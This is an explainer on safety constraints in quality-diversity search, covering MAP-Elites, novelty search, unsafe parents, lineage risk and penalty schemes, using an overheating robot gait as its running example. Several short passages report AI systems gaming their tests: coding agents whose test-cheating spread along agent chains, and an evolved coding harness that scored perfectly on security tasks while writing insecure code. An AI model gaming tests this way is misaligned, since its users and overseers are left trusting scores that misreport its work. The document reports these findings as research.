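# Handling Safety Constraints in Quality-Diversity Search

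## What is quality-diversity search, and how does an unsafe solution become a parent?

Quality-diversity search is a family of evolutionary algorithms that return a large collection of solutions to a problem, each good in a different way. A solution is any candidate the search produces, such as a set of parameters for a robot's gait, the shape of a wing or a program. Engineers want such collections because they seldom build the highest-scoring design. They may prefer another for reasons the score leaves out, or want an alternative ready when conditions change. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) puts the typical size of a collection at a few thousand solutions. The search breeds new solutions from those already in the collection, so an unsafe solution there can pass on its features.

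Evolutionary search is loosely modeled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with random solutions and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It then makes new solutions (offspring) from existing ones (parents), either by copying a parent with random changes (mutation) or by mixing two parents (crossover). In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a population of N solutions produces B offspring, the algorithm ranks all N + B by fitness, and the best N go on to the next round (Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues, 2025, *Dominated Novelty Search*). Every solution competes with every other, and the population tends to converge on variants of one winner.

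Quality-diversity algorithms take a second measurement, called the behaviour descriptor, which is a short list of numbers describing how a solution does its task rather than how well. Each solution competes only with others that behave similarly, within a region of behaviour called a niche. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues regard this local competition as the core difference from older evolutionary algorithms. Local competition also creates niches where unsafe solutions can survive.

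### The MAP-Elites loop

MAP-Elites is the most widely used quality-diversity method, according to *Extract-QD Framework* (2025). *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) first described it in detail. The user picks a score and a few dimensions of behaviour, then divides each dimension into intervals to form a grid. Each cell is a niche that keeps only the best solution found there so far, called its elite. The elites together form the archive.

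In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built an archive of this kind for a six-legged robot so that it could find another way to walk after losing a leg. Thirty-six numbers specified each gait, and the score was walking speed. The behaviour was the share of time each leg spent on the ground, divided into five levels from 0 to 100%. This gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and the search filled about 13,000 of them.

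MAP-Elites places a batch of random solutions in their cells and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose one elite from the archive at random, each with the same chance. This is the parent.
2. Copy the parent and mutate the copy. Some versions also cross it with a second elite.
3. Run the offspring, in simulation or on a real machine, and record its score and its behaviour.
4. Find the cell for that behaviour. If the cell is empty, store the offspring there. If the cell has an occupant, store the offspring only if its score is higher, and discard the occupant.

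An offspring can land in a different cell from its parent, and nobody can tell which cell before step 3. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues give the example of parameters that make a robot turn right. These parameters are useless for walking forward but promising for turning right, and they may also be a stepping stone, an intermediate solution from which a good forward gait later descends. A solution's chain of ancestors is its lineage, and in MAP-Elites a lineage can pass through many niches.

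Step 1 ignores the score, so the slowest elite in the archive is as likely to become a parent as the fastest. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pressure towards better solutions in a typical MAP-Elites run acts mainly at replacement (step 4). In an archive of 13,000 gaits, each elite has a 1 in 13,000 chance per draw, so a gait that keeps its cell for a million draws will parent about 77 offspring on average. Runs of that length are normal, and the six-legged robot's archive took millions of simulated trials.

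### Novelty search and its archive

Novelty search is an older relative that drops the score altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that a score often misleads a search, because the stepping stones to a good solution may themselves score badly. Their algorithm rewards a solution for behaving differently from what the search has already produced. The novelty score of a solution x is

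ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k solutions closest to x in behaviour, *dist* is a measure of behavioural difference that suits the task, and the user settles k by experiment. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.3. A high value means that x sits in a thinly visited part of the behaviour space. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past solutions, and a new solution enters that archive permanently if its score exceeds a threshold, ρ_min.

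When a two-legged robot is learning to walk, its first controllers fall over, and the search rewards those that fall in a new way. Once the search has used up the easy ways of falling, a controller has to stay upright for a while to count as new. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, this produced controllers that walked significantly further than those from a search that rewarded walking. However, the novelty score doesn't account for damage, so a fall that cracks a knee joint earns as much as an equally unusual fall that does no harm.

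The word "archive" means different things in MAP-Elites and standard novelty search. In MAP-Elites the archive is the pool of parents, since the algorithm has no other population. In standard novelty search the parents come from the current population, and the archive is mainly a memory of behaviours already seen. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, find that the usual explanation of this memory's role, that it stops the population from cycling through the same behaviours, is incomplete at best. In their toy problem, where all possible behaviours lie along a spiral, a large archive helped because it drove the population back through behaviours it had already visited. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries failed to cover the spiral, and consistent success required more than 1,000.

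This difference matters when moving a safety rule from one algorithm to the other. Deleting an unsafe solution from a MAP-Elites archive stops it from being a parent, but a solution deleted from a novelty archive can still be a parent if it is still in the population. Worse, the deletion removes the record of its behaviour, so similar behaviours can score as novel again.

### A fast gait that overheats

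Suppose we use MAP-Elites to find gaits for a four-legged robot. The score is speed over a trial of a few seconds, and the behaviour is again the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Mutation produces a gait that pushes off very hard with the hind legs and reaches 1.2 m/s. The gait relies mostly on one hip motor, which would overheat on a longer walk.

Real robots do overheat, although the gait described above is invented. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) worked with the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot that shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. Carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s with an ordinary learned gait, it reached that limit after 19 minutes. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a related robot, the Unitree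 A1, which lasted about 7 minutes with 3 kg on its back. Both gaits came from reinforcement learning rather than quality-diversity search, but how a gait was found doesn't affect how it heats the motors. Heat builds up much faster at extreme speed. The robot in *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill, and its most heavily loaded hip joint warmed by about 1.8 °C per second during an 86-second trial.

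At ordinary speeds, a short trial usually won't reveal the danger of overheating. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat in a motor raises its temperature by only about half a degree over 20 seconds, but raises the temperature at which it eventually settles by roughly twenty degrees.

A constraint is a requirement that a solution must meet whatever its score. Here it could be that every motor settles below 86 °C. The constraint violation measures how far a solution breaks the requirement, and is zero if the solution complies. If the hottest motor would settle at 98 °C, the violation is 12. A solution is feasible if it meets all its constraints and infeasible if it breaks any of them. When the constraints concern safety, "safe" means feasible and "unsafe" means infeasible. Plain MAP-Elites does not use the constraint violation, even if it has been measured.

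At step 4, then, the search has only the overheating gait's speed to judge it by. If its cell is empty, the gait is added, as it would be even at 0.2 m/s. After that, only a faster gait with the same pattern of leg contacts can replace it. A safe gait with that pattern loses if it reaches only 1.0 m/s, and a safe gait that reaches 1.5 m/s in the next cell is never compared with it. Because the hard push that makes this gait fast also makes it overheat, a safe gait fast enough to replace it may be rare or may not exist.

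An ordinary genetic algorithm would also keep this gait if speed were the only score. The two kinds of algorithm differ in how they treat mediocre unsafe solutions. A genetic algorithm that keeps only its best N solutions would soon drop an overheating gait that walks at 0.4 m/s. MAP-Elites can keep that gait until the end of the run if no faster one lands in its cell, and select it as a parent as often as any other elite.

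The overheating gait's offspring inherit most of its parameters, sometimes including the hard push. Some of them land in other cells, and one may be gentle enough to stay below 86 °C, which makes it a safe gait with an unsafe parent. If a faster gait later replaces the overheating one in its original cell, the descendants remain in the archive with no record of where they came from, because the default algorithm stores only a solution and a score for each cell. Anyone who wants to examine lineages has to add a record of parents before the run starts.

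### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, distinguish safety constraints from ordinary feasibility constraints. Breaking a feasibility constraint only yields a useless solution, whereas breaking a safety constraint, in their sense, does irrevocable harm during the evaluation itself, by wrecking equipment or injuring a patient. In one of their examples, a search for electrical stimulation settings on rats with spinal cord injuries, a bad choice sets back the animal's recovery. They therefore give the search a safety budget, often zero, which is the number of unsafe trials it may make before it has to stop. The search usually starts from a few solutions already known to be safe.

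By this definition the overheating gait breaks a safety constraint on a real robot that heat can damage, and merely a feasibility constraint in a simulator. A team that wants to "keep unsafe gaits out" may therefore have any of four things in mind:

- Not delivering an unsafe solution to the user. A reliable check on the finished archive achieves this, and the overheating gait may breed throughout the run.
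- Not using an unsafe solution as a parent. The search may try the gait, and may even store it as a record of what that niche can do, but never copies it.
- Not having an unsafe solution anywhere in the ancestry of what the search keeps. This property is safe ancestry, and it rules out the gentle gait described above, however cool its own motors run.
- Not trying an unsafe solution at all. The gait never runs, so the motor never heats up.

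Barring unsafe parents ensures that every solution has only safe ancestors if the initial solutions are all safe and every parent passes a correct safety test before it breeds. This guarantee fails if the test is wrong. For example, a gait that looked fine in a five-second trial can breed for thousands of generations before a twenty-minute walk shows that it is unsafe. Banning it as a parent at that point doesn't remove its existing descendants. The guarantee also fails if a team introduces the rule halfway through a run or starts from an archive that was bred without it.

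The longer a lineage is, the more chances there are for an unsafe solution to have been a parent in it. Calamita and colleagues measured lineage depth, the number of reproduction steps back to a founding solution, in a quality-diversity algorithm without a grid. Parents with shallow lineages were more likely to have offspring that entered the archive, but parents with deep lineages were more likely to have offspring that were still there 1,000 generations later. The association was moderate and is not direct evidence about safety, but it suggests that solutions that last tend to have many ancestors whose safety would need to be checked.

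Not trying an unsafe solution is the hardest of the four aims, because the search has to predict whether a solution is safe before testing it. Kim and colleagues describe a method from 2009 that finds the already tested solution whose parameters are closest to those of a new offspring. If that solution was unsafe, the method discards the offspring and generates another. They contrast it with optimisers from 2011 that test every offspring and then keep the unsafe ones out of the population, which stops them from becoming parents but doesn't protect the equipment during the test. Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, used a learned model to predict where a six-legged robot would end up after each candidate behaviour, and ran only the candidates predicted to keep it clear of obstacles. If the predictions were always right, this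 screening would achieve the other three aims as well, since a solution that never runs never enters the archive, but real predictions are sometimes wrong.

### Where a safety rule can act

A safety rule can enter the MAP-Elites loop at four points:

- In the score, a rule can deduct a penalty for each violation, as *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) does to discourage infeasible arrangements of objects from entering the archive.
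- At admission, a hard filter can refuse to store an unsafe solution, much as the walking robot of Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, adds a behaviour to its repertoire only from states inside a hand-defined safe set.
- At the choice of parent, the algorithm can require a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition for reproducing, or merely favour solutions that pass, as the MAP-Elites variant in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) favours those that complete their task.
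- After admission, pruning can remove a solution that a longer test has shown to be unsafe.

All four act too late to prevent the trial that first shows a solution is unsafe. A team that must avoid that trial needs another check between steps 2 and 3, after mutation and before the offspring runs. Even if the team can accept that trial, the overheating gait is hard to screen out early, because a penalty or an admission filter must rely on a few seconds of walking or on a model that predicts the final temperature. Pruning can wait for the twenty-minute walk, but the gait keeps producing offspring in the meantime.

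## Do good solutions descend from poor or unsafe ones, and does ancestry matter?

Barring the overheating gait from breeding does the search no harm if no good gait would have descended from it. Researchers who trace lineages find that good solutions often descend from solutions that behaved differently, and sometimes from ones that scored lower. Hardly anyone has studied whether good solutions descend from unsafe ones. The closest evidence is a 2008 study of ordinary constraints, in which solutions that broke a constraint would regularly produce offspring that met them all.

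### Ancestors from other niches

Mouret and Clune traced lineages in a search for small neural networks that detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel artificial retina contain an object. They scored each network by the percentage of all 256 retina patterns it classified correctly. The search used a 512 × 512 grid, with connection cost along one side and network modularity along the other. Most elites had parents nearby on this grid, and none of the sampled elites had a parent more than halfway across it. But when Mouret and Clune traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen elites, the lineages followed long paths through many regions. Four lineages from a preliminary draft are weak evidence, although the draft mentions that a later study in another domain replicated the result.

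Counting new elites gives a better idea of how common such moves are. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) used quality-diversity search to find sounds, and recorded how often a cell's new elite descended from the elite of another cell. It almost always did, compared with 63.2% of the time in earlier studies. Even at the lower figure, most new elites come from another cell, so a rule that stops one elite from breeding can affect cells far from its own.

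In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) asked whether varied ancestors are associated with better results. They evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated robots built from up to 20 modules. They scored each robot by the distance it covered in 20 seconds and assigned it to a niche by its numbers of fixed and moving modules. They compared MAP-Elites with two algorithms that optimize the score directly, one of which also rewards diversity, and ran each algorithm 30 times, with 100,000 evaluations per run.

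For every robot in a final population, the team listed all its ancestors and placed them in the grid. It then counted the cells they occupied (their coverage) and added up the scores in those cells (their QD-score). The ancestors in MAP-Elites did better on both measures. The algorithm that selected only for score produced far more ancestors per robot, but those ancestors had less varied bodies.

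A linear model that predicted the best score from these two ancestry measures had an R² of 0.91, so it accounted for about 91% of the variation in that score. This correlation could arise even if having varied ancestors did not improve the descendants, because ancestors and good scores both accumulate during a run, and MAP-Elites led on both.

In a second experiment, which tests cause more directly, Nordmoen and colleagues moved the final populations to two harder terrains and let each algorithm continue for 50,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites recovered best. But when the other two algorithms also started from the MAP-Elites population, the three did not differ significantly. The advantage seems to have come from the varied stock of parents rather than from how MAP-Elites continued the search.

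### Ancestors with lower scores

None of this shows that the useful ancestors were poor. A QD-score is a sum, so many mediocre ancestors can have the same score as a few excellent ones. Nordmoen and colleagues concluded that the ancestors in MAP-Elites were generally both varied and high-performing. They also cited a 2019 argument by Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret that MAP-Elites escapes dead ends because it keeps poor but novel solutions and builds on them later. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) starts from what looks like the opposite assumption, that the most likely stepping stones are local optima, meaning solutions that beat others with similar behaviour.

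I don't think these views conflict for MAP-Elites.

A gait that walks at 0.4 m/s is poor compared with the whole archive, but it may be the fastest known for its pattern of leg contacts.

Chen (2026) looked directly for lower-scoring ancestors in *Loreley*, a quality-diversity system in which AI coding agents edit a whole software project. Chen ran it seven times to speed up the compression program Zstandard, with 48 attempted edits and one winner per run. Chen called an ancestor "non-incumbent" if it scored below the best version so far when it entered the archive, so a search that kept only the best version would have discarded it. Four of the seven winners had such ancestors, 15 in all. The agents also saw other archived versions as inspiration. If those count as ancestors, six winners had a non-incumbent ancestor, but an agent may have ignored the versions it saw.

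A solution with a lower-scoring ancestor didn't necessarily benefit from it. Seven of the 15 lower-scoring ancestors had a final descendant that beat the best score at the time the ancestor appeared. The term "lower-scoring" is also broad, since it includes versions that scored just below the best.

Chen ran a comparison search that always edited the current champion, so it never built on a lower-scoring version. After 48 edits, Loreley's winners were on average 0.135% slower than the champion search's, with a 95% interval from 0.556% slower to 0.161% faster. Lower-scoring ancestors were common among Loreley's winners, but the champion search did about as well without them. Forty-eight edits may be too few for building on lower-scoring versions to help.

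Calamita and colleagues found that parents with deep lineages tend to have offspring that last, which suggests breeding from such parents more often. When they tried this on a simulated walking task called Omnidirectional Ant, the QD-score was 3.130 million, against 3.156 million for choosing parents at random. Favouring shallow lineages gave 3.125 million. These differences were all within the spread between repeated runs.

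One reason the rule didn't help may be that an offspring can stay in the archive for 1,000 generations without opening a new region or improving the best score in an old one, which are the only two ways to raise the QD-score.

Favouring high-scoring parents had a clearer effect, but only when the preference was strong. Under a mild preference, the top-ranked parent was about seven times as likely to breed as the bottom-ranked one, and the results matched those from choosing parents at random. A strong preference raised that ratio to about 22,000, and the QD-score fell by 64% in an archive of 4,096 solutions. The best score hardly changed, but coverage dropped from nearly the whole grid to about half. In this task, low-scoring parents seem to have helped variety but not the quality of the best solution.

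### Ancestors that broke a constraint

Score is a poor proxy for safety, since the overheating gait is fast and a slow gait may be safe. None of the lineage studies above labelled ancestors by safety, and Loreley never archived an edit that failed its checks. All 15 of Chen's lower-scoring ancestors had therefore met every requirement. If anything, they show that a search with a hard filter can still keep lower-scoring solutions that lead to better ones, at least when the filter removes few candidates, as in Loreley, where 313 of 336 edits were valid.

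No quality-diversity study appears to have labelled ancestors as safe or unsafe and then counted the good solutions descended from each. Some systems could not supply this data. For example, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a search that excludes a program from the pool of parents if a checking agent finds that it cheats the scoring, so flagged programs have no descendants to examine.

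The nearest match is an older paper on feasibility, *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues, 2008). It kept feasible and infeasible solutions in separate populations of 50. It bred the feasible ones for a better score and the infeasible ones for a smaller constraint violation, then placed each offspring in whichever population it qualified for. The test problem was purely mathematical and had three continuous variables, four yes-or-no variables and nine constraints.

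In one typical run of 5,000 generations, infeasible parents produced about three feasible offspring per generation. The rate was 3.5 in the first 100 generations and 3.3 in the last 100. The best solution requires a particular combination of the four yes-or-no variables. That combination first appeared among the feasible solutions in generation 20, then disappeared from that population. It appeared among the infeasible solutions in generation 26 and was present there in most later generations. The run ended at the known optimum to four decimal places.

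The infeasible population evidently preserved something valuable in that run, but it is less clear how far this applies to the overheating gait. Kimbrough and colleagues bred their infeasible solutions towards compliance, and the average violation shrank from 0.28 to 0.01, so by the end these parents were only just infeasible. The best solution also lay exactly on the constraint boundary. Plain MAP-Elites does not select unsafe elites for compliance, so they can become less compliant as they get faster. Kimbrough and colleagues expected infeasible parents to be of little use when the best solutions lie well inside the feasible region.

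There is some evidence that faults spread from a known bad source, but it comes from AI coding agents, not quality-diversity search. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), code that cheats its tests influenced a chain of otherwise clean agents, and on hard tasks the cheating persisted along some chains after the original source had left. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), language models that initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests refused only 70–75% after 500 steps of evolution. The paper tracked this decline by step, not by ancestor, so its results don't show whether unsafe parents were responsible.

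### Does passing a safety test settle the matter?

Suppose the overheating gait has a gentle offspring that passes its safety test. One can argue that the parent is now irrelevant, because safety depends only on the solution itself. A gait is a list of numbers, and the motors would reach the same temperature if those numbers had turned up in the first random batch. Rejecting the gait because of its parent may discard a good solution without making anyone safer.

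This objection is right if the test is perfect, because ancestry can't make a gait that we know is safe any less safe. But if the test sometimes misses hazards, a gait that passes may still be unsafe, and its parent is evidence about what the test may have missed. Offspring inherit most of their parameters, so the child of a gait that overheats is more likely to overheat than the child of one that doesn't.

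Some evolutionary algorithms already use ancestry in this way. *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (2023) addresses problems where running every test on every candidate is impractical. When a candidate hasn't taken a test, the algorithm estimates its score using that of the nearest ancestor that has. *Runtime phylogenetic analysis enables extreme subsampling for test-based problems* (2024) states the underlying assumption that offspring, on average, behave much like their parents. The gentle gait hasn't yet been tested on the twenty-minute walk, so this method would give it its parent's bad result.

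The origin of something can also matter when inspection finds nothing wrong with it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), language models trained on another model's paraphrases of unrelated text picked up that model's preference for a particular animal. Filtering out content about the animal did not prevent this, but the paper suggests that tracking the text's origin might.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for an invented case. Suppose that 50% of the children of unsafe parents have a hidden hazard, against 5% of the children of safe parents. The test misses 10% of hazards and never raises a false alarm. For 1,000 children of each kind:

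| | Unsafe parent | Safe parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the hazard | 500 | 50 |
| Have the hazard but pass the test | 50 | 5 |
| Are harmless and pass the test | 500 | 950 |
| Chance of a hazard after a pass | 50/550 ≈ 9.1% | 5/955 ≈ 0.5% |

In general, if a fraction p of the children have the hazard and the test misses a fraction m of hazards, the chance that a passing child is hazardous is

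pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Passing the test cuts the odds of a hazard by a factor of ten for children of both safe and unsafe parents, so the ratio between the two groups' odds doesn't change. A passing child of an unsafe parent is still about 17 times as likely to be hazardous as a passing child of a safe one. The test would have to miss only one hazard in 190 to bring the risk for passing children of unsafe parents down to 0.5%.

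Rejecting every child of an unsafe parent would remove the 50 hidden hazards among them, but also 500 harmless solutions. It is better to use ancestry to choose which solutions to test more carefully. If the twenty-minute walk catches every hazard, it would find one for every 11 passing children of unsafe parents, but only one for every 191 passing children of safe parents. A team that can run only a few long walks should use them on the children of unsafe parents.

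Evidence from ancestry also weakens quickly with each generation. Suppose the unsafe parent's passing child has a child of its own, which again has a 50% chance of the hazard if its parent has it and 5% if not. This grandchild has a 9% chance of the hazard before its test and a 1% chance after passing, compared with 0.55% after passing for the grandchild of a safe solution. One generation later, the figures are 0.57% and 0.55%. On these numbers, a rule that requires safe ancestry all the way back would reject many solutions because of distant ancestors that barely change the estimated risk.

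This calculation assumes that the test misses hazards at random, and I would expect that to fail in practice.

A child that inherits the hard push will pass a five-second trial just as its parent did. Passing is therefore almost no evidence about overheating, so the child's risk stays near 50%, and repeating the short trial doesn't help. The risk also falls much more slowly down the lineage, because the tests remove so few hazardous descendants.

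Selection can make the problem worse, since a search that rewards passing a test also rewards exploiting its gaps. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports an extreme case from a search over the software surrounding a coding agent. One evolved version got a perfect score on the 30 security tasks that guided the search but produced insecure code. A miss rate measured on ordinary solutions may therefore be far too low for solutions evolved against the test.

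Ancestry can also make a solution look more dangerous than it is. With crossover, a child of the overheating gait might take all its hind-leg parameters from its other, safe parent and inherit none of the hard push. Benecke (2026), in *Exploring the Population Dynamics of Evolutionary Algorithms using Gene Heritage*, points out that a family tree doesn't always show which parent supplied which feature, and develops an algorithm that traces every gene back to the initial population. With that record, a team could limit its suspicion to children that inherited the parameters that caused the overheating. But the team would first have to know which parameters those are, and it could then check any gait for them directly, regardless of its parents.

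## What happens when safety is part of the score?

The simplest way to get fewer unsafe parents is to lower their scores. If f(x) is the original score of a solution x and v(x) is its constraint violation, the search can rank solutions by a penalized score:

f′(x) = f(x) − λ · v(x)

The weight λ sets how much the score falls per unit of violation. A safe solution keeps its full score. The overheating gait reaches 1.2 m/s with a violation of 12 °C. With λ = 0.05 m/s per degree, its penalized score is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, so a safe gait at 1.0 m/s now scores higher.

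In MAP-Elites, however, the two gaits compete only if they land in the same cell.

### Choosing the weight

*Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) traces penalties to work by the mathematician Courant in the 1940s. *Constraint handling techniques for metaheuristics* (Lagaros, Kournoutos and colleagues, 2023) reports that penalties are still the most widely used way to handle constraints.

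The penalty weight λ has always been difficult to choose. If it is too low, the search spends much of its time on infeasible solutions, because the penalty is negligible next to the score. If it is too high, the search moves into the feasible region early and can't get back to the boundary, where the best solution often lies. It may also get stuck in one feasible region when a better one lies across an infeasible gap. In the extreme case, every infeasible solution ranks below every feasible one, which researchers call a death penalty. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius note in *Constrained Novelty Search* that if the first population contains no feasible solution, a search with a death penalty is random search until it finds one.

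Coello Coello describes an ideal called the minimum penalty rule, which sets the penalty just above the level at which an infeasible solution would come out best. The right penalty weight λ therefore depends on solutions that the search hasn't found yet. Suppose the fastest safe gait reaches 1.0 m/s. To put the overheating gait below it, λ must exceed 0.2/12 ≈ 0.017. But if another gait reaches 1.1 m/s and overheats by only 1 °C, λ must exceed 0.1, six times as much.

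Researchers have tried three broad approaches:

- **Constant penalties** keep the same weights throughout the run. One scheme in Coello Coello's survey sets a separate weight for each level of violation of each constraint, and needs 30 parameters for six constraints with two levels each.
- **Dynamic penalties** grow with time. Joines and Houck multiplied the violation by (C·t)^α, where t is the generation number. With C = 0.5 and α = 2, the weight is 25 in generation 10 and 2,500 in generation 100. In other researchers' tests, this method often converged too early, either on an infeasible solution or on a feasible one far from the best.
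- **Adaptive penalties** respond to the search. Bean and Hadj-Alouane lowered the weight if the best solution had been feasible in each of the last k generations, and raised it if the best had been infeasible in all of them. The user still has to choose k and the size of the adjustments.

Some adaptive rules are risky when the constraint concerns safety. Smith and Tate scaled the penalty by the gap between the best feasible score and the best score overall. When a feasible solution has the best score, the gap is zero, so infeasible solutions receive no penalty in that generation.

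*A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) lists much the same problems with penalties as Coello Coello's survey did twenty years earlier. Constant penalties depend on the problem, good dynamic ones are hard to design, and adaptive ones add extra parameters.

### An empty cell accepts any score

In MAP-Elites, a new solution's score, penalized or not, affects admission only if its cell already has an occupant.

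With a penalty weight of λ = 2, a solution with a score of 10 and a violation of 3 has a penalized score of 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. It still fills any empty cell it lands in. Parent selection ignores the score, so the solution is then chosen as a parent as often as a safe elite that scores 10. Raising λ to 1,000 lowers the penalized score to −2,990 but changes neither outcome.

The penalty starts to matter when a second solution lands in the cell, because it can then let a slower safe gait replace a faster unsafe one. But if no safe solution reaches the cell, an unsafe one will still occupy it at the end of the run. This could happen across whole regions of the grid when the behaviour itself is linked to the hazard, as it might be for gaits that rely mostly on the hind legs.

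The usual performance measures can hide the problem. Coverage counts the unsafe elite's cell as filled, and the QD-score goes up by 4.

A very high weight also does less harm in MAP-Elites than in a genetic algorithm. It can't act as a death penalty in a cell that only unsafe solutions reach, because one of them always stays. As λ grows, any safe solution beats any unsafe one in the same cell, and the unsafe solution with the smaller violation beats the other. But a slow safe gait can then displace a fast one that breaks the limit by only half a degree and might have been a useful parent. A low weight leaves more unsafe elites in place. The minimum weight differs from cell to cell, so a single λ may be more than enough in one cell and too low in another.

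In *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019) kept infeasible elites and used the constraint violations as the dimensions of the grid, with five levels per constraint, from zero to more than 1. The finished map showed how much relaxing each constraint would improve the score. They chose parents uniformly from the whole map. With four inequality constraints, a full grid has 5⁴ = 625 elites, only one of them feasible, so nearly all parents would be infeasible. On 18 benchmark problems, the basic method could not always compete with the best specialized algorithms, especially on problems with equality constraints. It suits a team that wants to study trade-offs in simulation, but not one that wants to breed solutions only from safe parents.

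### Three ways to repair it

A team can change the rule for empty cells, how it chooses parents, or how solutions compete within a cell. The table shows what happens when the same unsafe solution, with a score of 10 and a violation of 3, lands in a cell, followed by a safe solution with a score of 3.

| Rule | The unsafe solution reaches an empty cell | The safe solution arrives next |
| --- | --- | --- |
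| Penalty only, λ = 2 | Enters with a score of 4 | Fails to enter, since 3 is below 4 |
| Penalty with a score floor of 5 | Fails to enter | Fails to enter, since 3 is below 5 |
| Penalty with parents weighted by score | Enters, but breeds less often | Fails to enter |
| Feasible solutions first | Enters | Replaces the unsafe solution |

**A score floor** treats every empty cell as if it held a solution with some minimum score. As the table shows, a floor high enough to keep out the unsafe solution also keeps out safe ones with low scores. The floor also lets in unsafe solutions that score well enough. For example, a solution with the same violation but a score of 12 before the penalty gets in with a score of 6 after it.

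The team can fix both problems by deducting an extra fixed amount, larger than the whole range of possible scores, from every unsafe solution and setting the floor at the lowest score a safe solution can have. This admits every safe solution and no unsafe ones. But it is just a hard filter, and the team could get the same result by checking whether each solution's violation is zero.

**Weighting parents by score** changes how often each solution is chosen as a parent without altering the archive itself. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) describes parent selection that favours quality, novelty or "curiosity", a measure of how often a solution's offspring enter the archive. If the chance of selection is proportional to the penalized score, an unsafe elite that scores 4 among 99 safe elites that each score 10 is still chosen in 0.4% of draws, compared with 1% under uniform selection.

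A stronger preference would nearly stop it, but would also disadvantage low-scoring safe elites and, as in Calamita and colleagues' test, reduce coverage. Weighting parents by their violation alone could avoid some of this, because a slow safe gait would be chosen as a parent as often as a fast one.

Selecting parents by curiosity can work against a safety penalty. A parent's curiosity score rises whenever its offspring enters the archive, and even a penalized offspring can enter an empty cell. An unsafe elite at the edge of an unexplored region may therefore reach a high score by filling that region with more unsafe solutions. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues report that curiosity consistently outperformed many other ways of choosing parents, so a team may well want to use it. If so, the team should raise a parent's score only for safe offspring that enter the archive.

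**Ranking feasible solutions first** needs no λ at all. Lagaros and colleagues credit the method to Deb (2000), who compared solutions in pairs:

1. A feasible solution beats an infeasible one, whatever their scores.
2. Between two feasible solutions, the higher score wins.
3. Between two infeasible solutions, the smaller violation wins.

MAP-Elites can apply these rules when deciding whether a new solution replaces a cell's elite. A safe gait at 0.1 m/s would then replace the overheating one at 1.2 m/s. In a cell without a safe gait, the elite would be the gait that overheats least rather than the fastest. Selection would therefore push unsafe lineages towards compliance, much as Kimbrough and colleagues bred their infeasible population for smaller violations.

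*A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) includes a softer version that compares two solutions by score if neither breaks the constraint by more than a tolerance ε. With ε = 2 °C, a gait that settles at 87.5 °C can beat a slower safe one. Fast gaits near the limit remain available as parents, but the team has to check the finished archive against the real limit.

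Even the strict version lets an unsafe solution fill an empty cell and produce offspring. *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems* (2023) defines the goal as finding, for each niche, the best solution that meets every constraint, so a cell with only unsafe solutions should be empty at the end. A team can clear such cells after the run, but by then the unsafe solutions may have produced many offspring in other cells.

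### Penalizing novelty

Novelty search has no performance score to reduce. The penalty could be deducted from the novelty score instead, but Liapis and colleagues point out that it is unclear where to apply the deduction. The novelty score is an average of distances between solutions, so an unsafe solution affects its neighbours' scores as well as its own. The penalty could reduce the unsafe solution's own novelty score, or it could change the distances to that solution used in scoring safe ones.

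The example solution in section one had neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which gave it a novelty score of 0.3. Suppose this solution is safe and its nearest neighbour is unsafe. If we penalize only the neighbour's own novelty, the neighbour is less likely to breed, but the safe solution still scores only 0.3 because an unsafe solution has already behaved in nearly the same way.

Changing the distance to an unsafe neighbour can raise or lower a safe solution's novelty. If we ignore the unsafe neighbour and the next one is 0.7 away, the safe solution's novelty rises to (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5, and the search rewards safe versions of behaviours it has seen only in unsafe form. If we instead shrink the distance from 0.1 to zero, the novelty falls to about 0.27, and the search moves away from that kind of behaviour altogether. A team looking for a safe replacement for the overheating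 gait would want the first effect, but one that suspects any similar gait is unsafe might prefer the second.

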